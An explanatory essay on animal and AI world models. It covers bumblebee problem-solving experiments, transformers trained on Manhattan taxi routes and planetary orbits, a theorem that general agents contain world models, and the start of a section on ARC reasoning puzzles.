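Prisco defines insight as working out how a cause produces its effect without experimenting, imitating another animal or using prior knowledge. By this definition, a bee with insight would understand, before moving the ball, that standing on it would bring the flower within reach. The main alternative is that the bee combined two behaviours it had already learned, approaching blue flowers and pushing balls. Pushing a ball had led to sugar before, so a bee attracted to the flower but unable to reach it might well start pushing again. If it pushed the ball towards the flower, the ball would end up underneath, and the bee would only have to climb onto it.

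University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball", but the data page lists, as part of the preparation, an interaction in which bees moved the ball to get at a reward. In the earlier task they had to push the ball away from the flower, and they had never learned to bring a ball to a flower or climb on a ball. Repeating what had worked before would therefore not have solved the new problem.

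Pigeons have combined trained behaviours in a similar way. In 1984, the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the researchers hung the banana out of reach and placed the box away from it, the pigeons pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. This would have looked like Köhler's insight to an observer who had not seen the training. The bumblebees had much less relevant training than these pigeons, so their behaviour is harder to explain as a combination of trained behaviours.

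The barriers are evidence against the simplest version of the alternative, that the sight of the flower guides every push. But they don't rule out that a bee remembered where the flower was and pushed the ball as it went back there, without any idea of what the ball was for. In the experiment with two compartments, the researchers recorded whether each bee inspected the compartments before and between moves of the ball, and which side it inspected last. If success depended heavily on the last inspection, the bees may just have been returning to the place they had most recently checked.

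The control groups also don't show which part of the preparation mattered. Bees that had never met the ball may have failed because they were afraid of it, and Loukola gives overcoming this fear as a reason for the preparation. The successful bees had learned both that the ball was harmless and that pushing it got them sugar. Testing bees that had met the ball but had never got anything by moving it would separate the two effects. If those bees also solved the problem, the reward for pushing could not be the explanation.

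A single test also does not rule out trial and error, because a bee can try many things in 15 minutes. The researchers counted each bee's attempts and ball movements. Bhambore told CNN that the bees had solved the task without trial and error, but Loukola told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public carried, that some took longer and made more errors before succeeding. The bees that moved the ball directly to the hidden flower are better evidence of a goal than the average success rate.

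Outside researchers quoted in the press were mostly impressed. Lars Chittka, who studies bee behaviour and co-authored the relative-size experiment, told the Guardian that this was "the clearest demonstration yet" that bees know what is at stake. Tierwelt's *Hummeln lösen neue Aufgaben spontan* (2026) reported that the result also raised questions. James Nieh, a biologist who was not involved, made a more limited claim to CNN, that the bees can remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it. The evidence supports that claim well. This ability is a considerable achievement for an insect, and it does not require the bee to understand why the ball helps.

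To test for that understanding, researchers would have to make the ball useless while keeping everything else the same. For example, they could put the flower within reach, or offer a choice between a ball that will bear a bee's weight and one that will collapse. A bee that understands the ball's purpose should leave it alone in the first case and choose the solid one in the second, once it has had a chance to handle both. A bee that merely takes balls to flowers would still move the ball in the first case and show no preference in the second. Bhambore told Scientific American that the team hopes to find out whether bees can tell useful objects from useless ones.

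The claim that insects are rigid has often rested on equally limited tests. Strang, in *Bumblebees are more flexible than we knew*, points out that studies which found bees inflexible had changed the task rapidly and given the bees little experience after each change. Her own experiment included more changes but gave the bees more time with each, and they adapted. Fabre gave one wasp the same problem forty times, and in the experiments where bumblebees moved a ball, the ball was always the right thing to move. These tests cover too few conditions to show either that insects are rigid or that they understand what they are doing.

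## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Unlike biologists studying a bee, researchers studying artificial neural networks can read and change every internal signal while the network runs. In 2024, a team trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan and concluded, mainly from the models' mistakes, that they had not learned a coherent map of the city. Two years later, other researchers overturned that conclusion by looking inside one of these models and finding an accurate map, which the model did not always use correctly.

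### Learning a city from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, began with records of where New York taxis picked up and dropped off passengers in early 2014. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and generated routes through this network. Each training example listed an origin, a destination, a series of moves, each in one of eight compass directions, and a marker for the end of the route. The models never saw a map, and the examples didn't give the taxi's position after it set off, so a model could track it only by working it out from the moves.

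The researchers trained separate models on three sets of routes. The shortest-path set contained 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between a real pick-up and drop-off. For the noisy shortest-path set, they lengthened streets at random to imitate the effect of traffic and recalculated the shortest routes, which produced 31 million. The random-walk set contained 91 million routes, each starting at a random intersection and continuing for up to 100 random moves.

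All the models learned only to predict the next item in a list. To produce a route, a model receives an origin and a destination and repeatedly outputs its most likely next move. For pairs of intersections that were not in the training data, the shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A taxi driver who could do that would have a detailed mental map of Manhattan.

### Legal moves without knowledge of the position

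Earlier researchers had judged such models by whether the predicted next move was legal, which for a taxi means that a street leads that way from its current intersection. All three models chose legal moves almost every time. Vafa and colleagues used a variant of Connect-4 to explain why this is weak evidence.

In their variant, two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if the column still has room. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows, and a program picks columns at random without any information about the board. It can make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of positions with no full column is:

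(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

In more than 99% of positions, the program cannot make an illegal move, although it has no information about any of them.

Guessing works less well in Manhattan, because a typical intersection has only two legal moves out of eight. But many intersections have the same legal moves, so a model could choose a legal move by tracking the type of intersection the taxi is at, without knowing which one it is.

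### Compression and distinction

Two positions can allow the same next move but different moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole sequences of moves, relying on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of computation. The theorem implies that for any two different positions in such a system, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

Suppose a small town has 16 corners in a 4 × 4 grid, with two-way streets between neighbouring corners. The corner in the second column from the west and the third row from the south is labelled (2, 3). A taxi that starts at (1, 1) reaches (2, 2) whether it goes north then east or east then north. If two taxis take these different routes and have the same destination, the same further moves are legal for both. A model that accepts "east, east" after one route but rejects it after the other has made a compression error,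 because it has treated one position as two.

A taxi at (2, 2) and a taxi at (3, 2) can both legally move in all four directions, so no single move can tell the two corners apart. The sequence "east, east" can tell them apart, because it leads from (2, 2) to (4, 2) but takes a taxi at (3, 2) off the grid. A model that accepts that sequence from both corners has made a distinction error.

A transformer gives every move some probability, so the researchers counted a move as accepted if its probability was above 1%. In the compression test, they took two routes to the same intersection and sampled 30 continuations after one of them. The model passed only if it also accepted every move in all 30 continuations after the other route. The distinction test has two scores. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing sequences that the model treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of sequences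 treated as distinguishing that truly are.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
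| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The random-walk model distinguished different positions almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. That failure rate depends partly on the probability threshold the researchers chose for accepting a move. When they accepted any move with a probability above one in ten thousand, the model's compression score rose to 0.79 and its distinction scores stayed above 0.95.

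Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two models that play the board game Othello. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. The researchers also gave a version of the tests to general language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

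To see what map the taxi models' routes implied, the researchers generated 6,400 routes from each model and fed them to a program that reconstructs streets. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a made-up one whenever a model made an illegal move. Even for the random-walk model, the reconstructed map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The researchers then took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate. These routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so the researchers concluded that occasional slips with a correct map did not explain the model's results. They described the models as "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

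### Detours

Vafa and colleagues also ran a detour test, similar to one in which other researchers used a tunnel to force bees off course. As a model produced a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one from which the taxi could still reach the destination. The model then had to continue from the taxi's new position.

A single unexpected turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the shortest-path model's routes. Its routes averaged about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of becoming a detour, the chance that a route contains at least one is:

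1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32

With detours at that rate, 31% of the model's routes failed, which is about what one would expect if nearly every detour were fatal.

The random-walk model handled detours far better. With detours at three quarters of its moves, 74% of its routes were still valid. When the researchers always substituted the legal move that the model rated least likely, 51% were valid. This is robustness more than flexibility, because random walks consist of arbitrary turns, and training on 91 million of them gave the model a lot of practice at continuing from arbitrary positions. The shortest-path model's training data contained no examples of a taxi leaving the best route.

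### Reading and changing the model's position

A model that turns onto a street that does not exist may have a faulty map, or it may have lost track of its position on a correct one. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examines the internal signals of the random-walk model to determine which.

A transformer processes its input in layers. In this model, each layer's state after each move is a list of 1,600 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 1,600-dimensional space. The researchers ran the model on many routes and averaged its states at each intersection. They then used the nearest average to guess the intersection from a state on a new route. For 99.6% of intersections, the guess was right at least 90% of the time.

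That result did not settle the matter. Vafa and colleagues had already trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal state as input, which correctly identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. To find out whether the model used its position signal, Beckmann and colleagues altered it, an edit they call teleportation.

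Suppose the destination is one move east of intersection X and one move north of intersection T. When the taxi reaches X, the model should output "east". The researchers then subtract the signal for X from the model's internal state and add the signal for T. If the model uses this signal to choose its move, it should now output "north", even though its input hasn't changed. The model made the correct move for T in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the researchers used the signals of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of intersections.

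A map must also contain the streets between intersections. The researchers fitted a readout that takes the model's internal state and a possible move, and predicts which intersection the move leads to. The readout was correct for 89.2% of legal moves at intersections that they had not used to fit it.

The model tracks its position by building on its recent estimates. On routes of about 30 moves, the researchers could decode the current intersection 99.8% of the time, but only 14.8% of the time when they erased the position signals from all earlier moves. Keeping the last six signals raised this to 91.7%. A desert ant similarly updates a running total and doesn't need to remember its whole path.

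Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass," a signal for the direction from the taxi to its destination. They grouped the model's states by this direction, and the group averages formed a rough circle, so the angle around the circle indicates the direction. When they set the angle themselves at every move, the taxi went in the chosen direction, with a typical error of 18° over 12 moves. With the signal removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of routes that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The model thus uses the position signal to stay on real streets and the compass to reach distant destinations.

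### How a model with a good map makes illegal turns

The model has to represent about 4,500 intersections, and nearly all the variation among their signals lies in 244 of its 1,600 dimensions. Only 244 directions can be at right angles to one another in such a space, so the signals for most intersections have to overlap with others. On average, an intersection's signal is only 48° from the closest other signal in this space. Researchers call this kind of storage superposition.

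Because of the overlap, a signal for one intersection also registers partly as a signal for others. Suppose the taxi is at A, and the signal for A has a strength of 100. The cosine of 48° is about 0.67, so the model's state also contains a signal of 67 for the neighbour B, and A leads by 33. If the signal for A weakens to 40, the signal for B falls to 27, and A leads by only 13. A disturbance that adds 20 to B alone is harmless when A is at 100, but it puts B ahead when A is at 40. The model then acts as if the taxi were at B and may make a move that is legal only there.

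The position signal was weakest late in long routes when the destination was still far away. Such states were rare in training, where the destination was typically 9 moves from the origin, compared with 32 in the routes that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. States at least 60 moves into a route with at least 20 still to go made up 0.1% of ordinary states. They made up 5.4% of states on the longer routes but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

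When the model mistakes one intersection for another, its next move is usually still legal, because intersections with similar signals tend to have the same legal moves. The model can then use its earlier position signals to recover its place.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures in both the detour and compression tests to long journeys. A single forced move did not noticeably disturb the position signal, but repeated forcing kept the taxi far from its destination for a long time. In the compression test, the model correctly located the shared intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs examined, including the 94 that failed. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination from 1–4 moves away to 61–99 moves away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test was designed to reveal whether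 a model treats two routes to one place as equivalent, but here it mostly measured how well the model handles long journeys.

This also explains why the check on the reconstructed map was misleading. The check compared the model's errors with random ones, but errors from interference depend on which intersections have similar signals, and they cluster on difficult stretches of a route.

If weak position signals cause the errors, strengthening the correct signal should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the signal for the true intersection after every move. The share of the long routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with forced detours from 63% to 72%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed. Interference between similar intersections also doesn't explain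 every error, because in 29% of the illegal moves on the long routes, the true position signal had become so weak that the strongest competing signal was for an intersection with almost no similarity to the right one.

Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the random-walk model was unreliable but wrong about why. Having an accurate map and knowing one's position on it are separate abilities, and a model needs both to pass a test of complete routes.

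### The shortest-path models

Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to all three of the original models and found that the one with the most impressive routes had much less of a map.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
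| Destinations of moves read correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

The figure of 12.7% understates how much information about position the shortest-path model contains. When the researchers trained a probe instead of comparing averages, its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 53.9% for the averages in the same experiment. But teleportation worked less often with the probe's directions (20.5% of the time) than with the averages (35.5%), and neither kind of edit gave the researchers much control over the model's next move.

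All three models had a working compass. In a city laid out largely as a grid, a sense of direction and some knowledge of common street patterns might be enough for many routes, but would be little help after an unexpected turn. This is only a guess at how the shortest-path model works, because Beckmann and colleagues analysed the random-walk model in far more detail.

The difference between the models probably comes from the kind of routes they were trained on. The shortest-path model is also smaller and had much less data. But the noisy shortest-path model is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more data in total, because it was trained on its smaller set of routes five times, and it still did badly on every measure except the compass. Shortest paths rarely use some streets and never turn back, so a model can predict them without learning what would happen if the taxi went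 another way.

The random-walk model can navigate better than its own routes suggest. It imitates the wandering in its training data, and on one set of journeys its successful routes were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. Beckmann and colleagues found a signal that controls this wandering. Changing it cut the average to 1.26 times the shortest distance, while the share of routes that reached the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. The random-walk model had a better map than the shortest-path model, even though its original routes made it look like the worse navigator.

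### Planets without gravity

Before anyone had found the taxi model's map, the team behind the taxi experiment published another behavioural test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The test gives a trained model a small amount of data about a new task and examines how the model extrapolates. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so a learner must favour some rules over others. This preference is its inductive bias. A model that has learned how some part of the world works should favour rules that fit that knowledge.

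Their main example was planetary motion. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems. For two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

The researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, and its predictions became almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

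The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's predicted forces. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the force does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses and distances, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer had learned to predict orbits, but what it had learned was of little use for predicting forces.

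Vafa and colleagues also examined what models learn from Othello. When a model was trained further to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one. In tests on new tasks, models also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. The random-walk taxi model groups intersections in the same way but still represents each one separately, so such grouping does not prove that a model lacks more detailed information.

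*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the planet model had failed to learn about forces. One reason was that the original researchers had divided each coordinate in the data into 7,000 intervals and given each its own arbitrary code, so the model had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It never learned this well, and without accurate positions it could not calculate distances.

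Liu and colleagues gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. The result depended on how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal state almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, it was the other way round. Over a short time step Δt, the next position of a planet is approximately:

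r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here a is the acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given only the two latest positions has to work out the acceleration to predict well, whereas one given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

The transformer with the long history was closer to Kepler and the one with the short history was closer to Newton. Kepler's method gave more accurate predictions. A model may therefore have learned something systematic about orbits even if researchers don't find Newton's law in it. But Liu and colleagues read these quantities with probes and did not alter them, so the evidence that the models use them is weaker than the evidence from teleportation in the taxi model.

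### Training models to summarise the past

An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier item in its input, so its training does little to make it condense the past into a summary of the current situation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training objective that encourages this. During training, a small extra network receives the transformer's current internal state and the next item, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. The extra network doesn't receive the earlier items, so it can predict well only if the current state already contains everything relevant about them. In the taxi case, that is mainly the position and the destination. The transformer doesn't need the extra network after training.

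On the random-walk routes, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and increased the share of valid routes with 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. The reconstructed map still had some false streets, but fewer than before. Beckmann and colleagues later examined this model too and found that it lost track of its position less than half as often as a similar model with ordinary training.

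Longer training may have helped as much as the new objective. The original random-walk model was trained on one pass through its data and scored 0.50 on compression and 74% with detours. The ordinary model in the newer comparison was smaller but was trained on six passes through the same data, and it scored 0.65 and 85% without any new objective. A rival method, which trains the model to predict several future moves at once, also reached 95% with detours but did not improve compression.

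A related method had only a slight effect on a model trained on shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict several moves ahead while keeping its internal predictions close to the states it would reach. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes with 1% random detours rose from 69% to 73%. The comparison is inexact because the methods differ, but it suggests that a better training objective cannot make up for routes that contain little information about the city.

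These taxi and planet models are tiny compared with the models behind frontier AI agents, and each does a single job. Finding a map in the random-walk model but not in the shortest-path model is therefore no evidence either way about whether a frontier agent has an accurate world model. Teoh and colleagues also tried their method on a general language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and its average score on standard multiple-choice tests barely changed, from 58.8% to 59.2%. The methods that worked on the taxi model are hard to extend to frontier agents. Beckmann and colleagues could decode positions because they knew which of about 4,500 intersections the taxi was at after every move, but nobody has a complete list of the situations that an agent may encounter when it writes software or browses the web. A theorem about agents that succeed at many different goals instead draws conclusions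 about world models from behaviour alone.

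## A theorem on what success at many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent's behaviour alone can show that it has a world model. The agent must come close to the best possible success on a wide range of goals. Its choices between goals then contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to its actions.

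The result bears on an old dispute about whether intelligent behavior requires a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine could act intelligently without any internal representation of the world, because it could keep sensing the world directly. Developers have since trained many capable agents without building in an explicit model. A theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970 was supposed to prove that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that, under the theorem's definition, even a controller that always takes the same action would be a model.

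### The setting

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent chooses among a finite number of actions. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ is called a transition probability. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of all these probabilities with a known limit on its error. They assume that the probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions.

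The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of such steps, and its depth is the number of steps. A composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its goal and everything that has happened so far. The failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal can fall below that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every composite goal up to some depth n.

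### The error bound

Let p be a true transition probability and p̂ the estimate recovered from the policy. For any n greater than 1:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives the largest possible error when p is 0.5.

| Failure rate | Goals up to depth 101 | Goals up to depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

The bound shrinks as the goals get deeper and as the agent gets better. When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success must have accurate information if it does so on deep enough goals.

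Rare events are an exception. If an outcome happens once in a thousand attempts (p = 0.001), an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 101 could be wrong about p by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. The agent may therefore have no information about that outcome, even if it is disastrous.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot stands in front of a jammed door that opens on 35% of pushes. An evaluator who wants to recover that figure gives the robot a composite goal with two alternatives:

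- Turn left first, then push the door 20 times, with at most k of the pushes opening it.
- Turn right first, then push the door 20 times, with more than k of the pushes opening it.

After each push, the robot returns to the closed door and tries again. Its first turn commits it to one alternative, so the evaluator can see which one it predicts is more likely to succeed. The evaluator then repeats the choice with different values of k.

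| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Right |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Right |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Left |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. This is exact only by luck, because the robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38. With 200 pushes, it would switch at k = 70, and the range would narrow to about 0.348–0.353. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the door and push it and one for the outcome, so 20 pushes make a goal of depth 41.

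An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. If δ is 0.2, it must still switch at 7, because the worse alternative at 6 or 7 has less than 80% of the better one's chance of success. If δ is 0.4, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving estimates from 0.30 to 0.40.

The evaluator only needs to see the robot's first turn and never has to watch it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations. The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the agent does not need to succeed at every goal up to depth n.

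### Agents with only immediate goals

The procedure fails for an agent that pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that no other procedure would work either. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for every transition probability.

To open the door in one step, a robot only has to pick the action most likely to open it. If pushing is at least as good as any other action, a robot that always pushes does as well as possible, whether pushing works 35% of the time or 95%. The size of the probability matters only when a goal requires weighing several outcomes against each other.

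### Randomised agents, simpler goals and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided their failure rate is below one half. The method needs this limit because a robot that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always achieve at least half of the best possible success, and nothing could be learned about the door from its choices. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With δ = 0.2, a robot that randomises could favour either alternative at k = 6 and k = 7.

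Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are sufficient. The goal "at most 7 openings in 20 pushes" covers 137,980 different sequences of successes and failures. His version compares only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. For the jammed door, one success has a probability of 0.35, two failures in a row about 0.42, and three failures in a row about 0.27. The best robot therefore chooses two failures over one success, but one success over three failures. Those two choices are enough to show that the probability of success is between 0.32 and 0.38. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

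His extension to environments that the agent cannot fully observe applies even to an agent that gets the same observation in every state. Such an agent cannot tell where it is, but it must still have accurate information about the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. A blind robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it 20 times, so it needs its information only to choose the first turn. It may achieve the goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals referred to the robot's observations instead, a blind robot could be perfect without any information about the transitions.

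Another extension, Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, avoids this oddity by recovering how the agent's observations change. It assumes that the environment resets between episodes, which lets an evaluator recreate a situation and question the agent again.

Real agents also have to work out which environment they are in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must succeed in several environments without being told which one it faces. If two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there, the agent's memory must distinguish them, but this does not require a full model of either one. The researchers could recover the local transition probabilities only by also assuming that the memory held enough information to predict success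 at a further set of goals.

### Why the range of goals matters

Success at a single goal reveals far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who starts with no information about an environment and learns the best policy for one fixed way of scoring its states. The observer gains just enough information to specify the best action in each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits. The full table has 1,900 independent probabilities, each of which could take many bits to specify.

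A desert ant with a single home vector can get home from many places, but home is still one goal, so the theorem gives no reason to credit the ant with a model of the terrain. Success on a benchmark of similar tasks doesn't imply a broad model either, even if there are thousands of tasks, because an agent could do well on all of them with accurate information about only the few transitions they share. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that the only distinctions success can force an agent to represent are those its goals test.

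The goals must also vary in the right way. Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the theorem feel "unnatural" and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. They have a point, because asking a robot to choose between "at most 7 openings" and "more than 7" is close to asking how often the door opens, so good choices naturally reveal the answer. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also suffice, and Cifuentes's simpler goals support this. But nobody has shown that the tasks people give AI agents, such as fixing bugs or booking travel, form such a set. A long software task may have hundreds of steps without testing any one transition precisely, so succeeding at it is not equivalent to succeeding at a deep goal.

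All the goals in the theorem also belong to one unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues compare the theorem with an earlier result about agents that cope with changes in the environment itself, and conclude that coping with such changes requires strictly more knowledge. An agent may correctly predict that two things will change together without knowing which causes the other. That is enough for new goals in the same environment, but may not be enough once an experimenter interferes with one of the two.

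### Information in the policy

The theorem proves that the information is in the agent's policy, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they cannot show that the agent uses the model for a specific purpose, such as planning. A long list of the correct first turn for every question about the door would produce the same estimates as a robot that imagined the pushes and counted the openings. The paper's title and that of its conference version, *General agents need world models*, could both suggest a separate component inside the agent, which the proof does not establish.

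The term "world model" is part of the difficulty. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers use it for systems as different as learned simulators and video generators, and that some would say any policy implicitly contains one. The theorem supports only this last, weakest sense. To find out whether an agent uses the information, researchers have to change its internal signals, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model.

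An accurate model also doesn't guarantee success at many goals, because an agent that has one can still plan badly. Querying such an agent's policy may miss information that a probe of its internal signals would find.

### Approximating the condition in a test

No real agent comes close to the best possible success on every goal, so it matters whether the method still works when an agent fails on some of them. Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then recovered the transition probabilities using a simpler version of the method. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which made the theorem's guarantee useless. The method still worked, and with goals up to depth 600, the average error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least training to 0.031 for those with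 the most.

Deeper goals reduced the error much more for the better-trained agents. Going from depth 10 to depth 600 cut it from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of training, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with 500. The remaining error presumably came from what the agents had learned. But these agents were built with an explicit model and used it to plan their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but provides no evidence that agents trained without one develop it.

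Nayebi's theorems can still apply when an agent fails at some goals, because they require only that it does well on average over a specified set of test goals. They also allow the agent to choose at random. The theorems suggest a practical method in which an evaluator asks the agent to choose between betting on an event, such as a software change passing its tests, and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The evaluator repeats the question with different chances. If the event has a 70% probability, the agent should prefer betting on it to seven of ten lotteries whose chances run from 5% to 95% in equal steps. A simple bet for or against the event would reveal only whether the agent considers it more likely than not.

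The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes mistakes. For K lotteries and an average shortfall δ̄ from the best possible success, the average squared error is at most:

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no shortfall, the typical error is at most 0.05. A shortfall of 1% raises that limit to 0.15. Bets are also close to direct questions. A language model might answer them well from what it has read but fail to use the same information when it acts. An evaluator would therefore also need tasks that don't mention the probability but whose best plan depends on it.

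Measuring an agent's shortfall also requires knowing the best possible result. An evaluator can find this in a small simulated environment, and can also compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones there, without assuming that the agent is competent. On the open web, nobody knows the best possible result. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure still recovers an agent's model if the agent's choices are consistent with it, but that model may be wrong.

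*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined an agent in such a simulated environment, a grid in which it had to reach a goal. The study compared the agent with the best possible policy while varying the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the structure of the goals. The agent did worse on harder grids but coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same. Probes of the model found only a coarse internal map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

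## AI agents on puzzles and games they have not seen

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning and published a set of puzzles designed so that training on similar tasks would help little. In each puzzle of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AI systems did badly at first, but after a 2024 competition, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 88% of a held-out set. It is not clear from the score whether o3 found the rules the designers intended.

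### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule was intended, unintended but consistent with all the examples, or wrong.

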